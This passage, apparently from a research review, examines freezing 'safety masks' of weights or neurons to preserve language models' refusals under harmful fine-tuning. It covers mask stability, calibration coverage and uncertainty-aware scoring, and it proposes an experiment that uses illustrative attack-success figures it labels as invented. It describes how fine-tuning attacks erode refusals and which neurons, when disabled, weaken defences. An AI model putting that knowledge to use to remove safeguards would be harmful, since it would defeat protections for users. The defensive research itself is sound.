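A repeatable selection can also fail to protect. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* measured the depth at which restoring a model's original internal activity brings back its refusals after harmful fine-tuning. In each of six models, the average depth was the same after 50 harmful examples as after 100. But when the researchers froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training with 100 examples, refusals still fell almost to zero, because training had changed the layers above. However, a safety classifier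 rated the partly frozen models' answers as less harmful. In all four models compared, freezing these layers also preserved more refusals on average than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere when training used fewer harmful examples.

### Why safety masks may behave differently

Many safety masks are much smaller than Aguilar's, and swapping weights near a tighter cutoff can matter more. In Aguilar's model, weights in the top 20% held on average about six times as much drift-value as those ranked between 20% and 35.2%. A 1% mask also tends to vary more between samples.

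Qi and colleagues' 90% mask is an exception. Its cutoff lies among the lowest-scoring weights, so calibration noise should mostly swap one unimportant weight for another.

A more serious problem arises if the calibration set omits a whole category of harm. Suppose it covers nine of ten categories, and after fine-tuning the attack success rate is 5% in each of those nine and 55% in the tenth. If a developer tests all ten equally often, the average is 10%, which may look acceptable. If the omitted category makes up only 2% of the test prompts, the average is 6% and the failure is almost invisible. Adding more requests from the other nine categories to the calibration set would make the mask more repeatable without protecting the tenth.

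Aguilar avoids this kind of averaging by measuring retention as the lowest of three test scores. Safety researchers could similarly report attack success in the worst category. But the lowest score still reflects only the abilities tested. When Aguilar added MMLU to the tests on Qwen3-1.7B, the drift-value mask beat a random one by 0.031, compared with 0.076 on the original measure.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* also provides some evidence that different sets of neurons can support refusals. Its defence improved refusals in five code-writing models without choosing any neurons to protect. Of the safety neurons identified beforehand, 30% to 42% lost activity under attack and regained it with the defence. Refusals improved even though this recovery was uneven. However, the result concerns neuron activity, so it doesn't show that different frozen masks would work equally well.

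### Larger samples and smoother scores

Enlarging the calibration set is the simplest remedy, but in Aguilar's test it improved stability without improving retention. For refusals, variety probably matters more than size. A developer could use the same number of requests from each harm category and calculate each weight's average score within each category. Suppose one weight scores 0.010 on malware requests and 0.001 on nine other categories, while another scores 0.002 on all ten. The second weight has the higher overall average (0.0020 against 0.0019), but ranking weights by their highest category average would put the first one ahead. This rule would also favour weights with one average that is high by chance, so each category would need enough requests to keep the noise low.

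Smoothing scores over training steps measurably helps. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a mask based only on the latest batch of 64 examples depended heavily on which examples that batch contained. A moving average with a factor of 0.9 draws mainly on about the last ten batches, and one with a factor of 0.99 draws mainly on about the last hundred. The table shows average scores on the ten-point scale, all with 1% masks.

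| How the mask is computed | LLaMA-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Static, rescaled by layer | 7.82 | 8.36 |
| Refreshed, latest batch only | 7.81 | 8.39 |
| Refreshed, factor 0.9 | 7.90 | 8.50 |
| Refreshed, factor 0.99 | 7.98 | 8.57 |

Without smoothing, the refreshed mask did about as well as the rescaled static mask, so nearly all the benefit of refreshing over that static mask depended on smoothing. This is the best available evidence that reducing noise can improve a small mask, and it contrasts with Aguilar's result for much larger masks.

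The link to stability is still indirect. A longer average includes more examples, which reduces noise, but it also gives more weight to what the model was learning earlier. Lin and colleagues don't report how much the masks overlapped at each level of smoothing, and they didn't measure refusals.

### Scores that include their own uncertainty

Researchers working on pruning tried to account for noisy scores several years ago. *PLATON* (2022) keeps a moving average of each weight's importance and treats the gap between that average and the latest score as a measure of uncertainty. It then ranks weights by

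smoothed importance × uncertainty

*PLATON* scores each weight by multiplying its smoothed importance by its uncertainty. A weight with an importance of 0.003 and an uncertainty of 0.001 scores 0.000003, so it ranks above a weight with 0.004 and 0.0005, which scores 0.000002. The method keeps such uncertain weights because a low importance score may be only a temporary dip. It outperformed the methods it was compared with, especially when only about 10% of the weights remained.

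The same caution makes sense for freezing, because leaving an important weight free can damage the old behaviour, while freezing an unimportant one usually limits learning only slightly. But if the mask has a fixed size, every uncertain weight that enters it displaces another. Multiplying the average score by its uncertainty would also rank a weight with a perfectly constant score last, however important it was. Adding a multiple of the uncertainty to the average would avoid that problem.

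In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead test statistically whether each neuron is more active on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. They compare 200 prompts of each kind and apply a correction meant to keep the expected share of irrelevant neurons among those that pass at or below 5%. They also remove neurons that respond strongly to exam questions.

This limits false selections but doesn't determine where to put the cutoff. The two kinds of prompt produce different activity in almost every neuron, so Zhao and colleagues keep a fixed number of top-ranked neurons. Neurons with nearly equal scores can still swap ranks. Holding the selected neurons at the activity typical of harmful prompts reduced the average success rate of four types of jailbreak to 2% or less. That intervention forces the neurons to signal harm, whereas freezing their parameters still lets their activity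 change with their inputs.

### Larger units

Ranking neurons or layers instead of single weights reduces the number of near-ties, but it doesn't always make the selection stable. When Behrouzi and colleagues trained their probe with different seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by 63% to 74% in Qwen2.5 and Phi models, less than in their other models. Most of the neurons that changed were borderline. They also report high overlap between selections from different collections of harmful prompts, so in those models the probe's seed may matter more than the source of the prompts.

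Freezing whole columns instead of single weights can make a mask simpler to compute and describe, but it didn't make masks clearly more repeatable or protective in Aguilar's tests. With 512 blocks of text, masks from SSU, the published column method, had an overlap of 0.929, compared with 0.933 for drift-value masks of single weights. SSU also retained slightly less in the main comparison, though Aguilar doesn't treat that difference as established.

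### Freezing the union or the intersection

A developer who has computed several masks can freeze their union, meaning every weight that appears in at least one mask. If the masks are small, this still leaves most of the model's weights free to train.

The ten 1% gradient-times-weight masks that Li and colleagues computed for a Llama 2 chat model had a joint overlap of 0.29, so together they cover at most 2.8% of the scored weights. Freezing all ten would leave the rest free to change. Masks from separate harm categories might overlap less, but even five 1% masks with no weights in common would cover only 5%.

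Freezing weights may impair learning somewhat. Lin and colleagues found that average scores peaked with 1% of the weights frozen and fell from 2% upwards. However, their method freezes the weights with the largest gradients on the current training data, which are often those that most need to change for the new task. A union of refusal masks should interfere less, although many of its weights also matter for ordinary tasks. Aguilar's models learned about 99% of the new facts with a much larger share of their weights frozen.

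A union of masks can look better than a single mask simply because it covers more weights. A fair test of whether combining masks helps would compare a 2.8% union with the 2.8% of weights that have the highest average score over all ten datasets, and with a random 2.8%. If the datasets are samples from one source, the average is probably better, because the union also includes weights that scored high once by chance. If the datasets cover different harms, the union can protect weights that matter for only one of them. Neither the union nor the average would help much if most of the damage comes from small changes spread over the other 97% of the model.

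The intersection contains only the weights that all the masks share. In this example, it covers between 0.3% and 0.8% of the weights, depending on how the remaining weights are spread over the ten masks. *SafeNexus* (2026) uses an intersection to find safety neurons shared by different types of input. Disabling these neurons weakened the model's defences markedly, and the paper compares this with disabling the same number of random neurons. The shared neurons therefore matter, but the experiment doesn't show that protecting them alone would be enough.

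For freezing, an intersection is more repeatable but covers less, because it leaves out backup neurons and weights that matter for only one harm. The union is the better starting point when missing an important weight is worse than freezing an unnecessary one.

### Swapping the masks

No published study seems to have frozen masks from two harm categories in turn and tested each mask on both. The closest safety evidence comes from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, in which disabling neurons changed whether eight of ten models refused new kinds of request, not only how they worded their refusals. However, that test did not involve fine-tuning.

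The experiment could use cybercrime requests as category A and drug requests as category B. A researcher would compute a mask from each category, then fine-tune several copies of the same model, each with mask A, mask B, a different random mask or no mask. Within each matrix, all the masks should freeze the same number of weights. The copies should see the same examples in the same order, and the researcher should repeat the comparison with several training seeds. After fine-tuning, each copy would answer new requests from both categories. The researcher should also measure performance on the new task, since a model can keep its refusals by learning little.

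This design follows the advice in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) to change one variable at a time. For example, fine-tuning datasets of different sizes also lead to different numbers of training steps, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of their content. The paper also recommends estimating the uncertainty of safety measurements and testing models under all the generation settings available to users.

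The table gives invented attack success rates for two possible outcomes.

| Frozen mask | Interchangeable masks: A | Interchangeable masks: B | Category-specific masks: A | Category-specific masks: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| From category A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| From category B | 20% | 20% | 35% | 20% |

A single figure can measure how much protection depends on matching the mask to the test:

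specificity = ½ × [(rate on B − rate on A with mask A) + (rate on A − rate on B with mask B)]

The result is 0 points for the interchangeable masks and 15 points for the category-specific ones. The formula cancels any constant difference in difficulty between categories or in quality between masks. The random masks are still necessary, because specificity would also be zero if neither mask protected anything.

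With 400 test requests in each category and rates near 25%, specificity would have a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of requests alone. Differences between training seeds would add to this error. The experiment could easily detect an effect of 15 points, but would need more requests and runs to detect one of 3 points. The fine-tuning also has to weaken refusals enough for a good mask to make a visible difference, but not so much that every mask fails.

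Comparing two masks made from separate samples of category A would test stability directly. If the two masks protected equally well against cybercrime requests but both failed on drug requests, a larger cybercrime sample would not help, and the developer would need to add drug requests to the calibration set. Repeating the experiment with 1%, 10% and 35% masks would show whether smaller masks depend more on the calibration sample.
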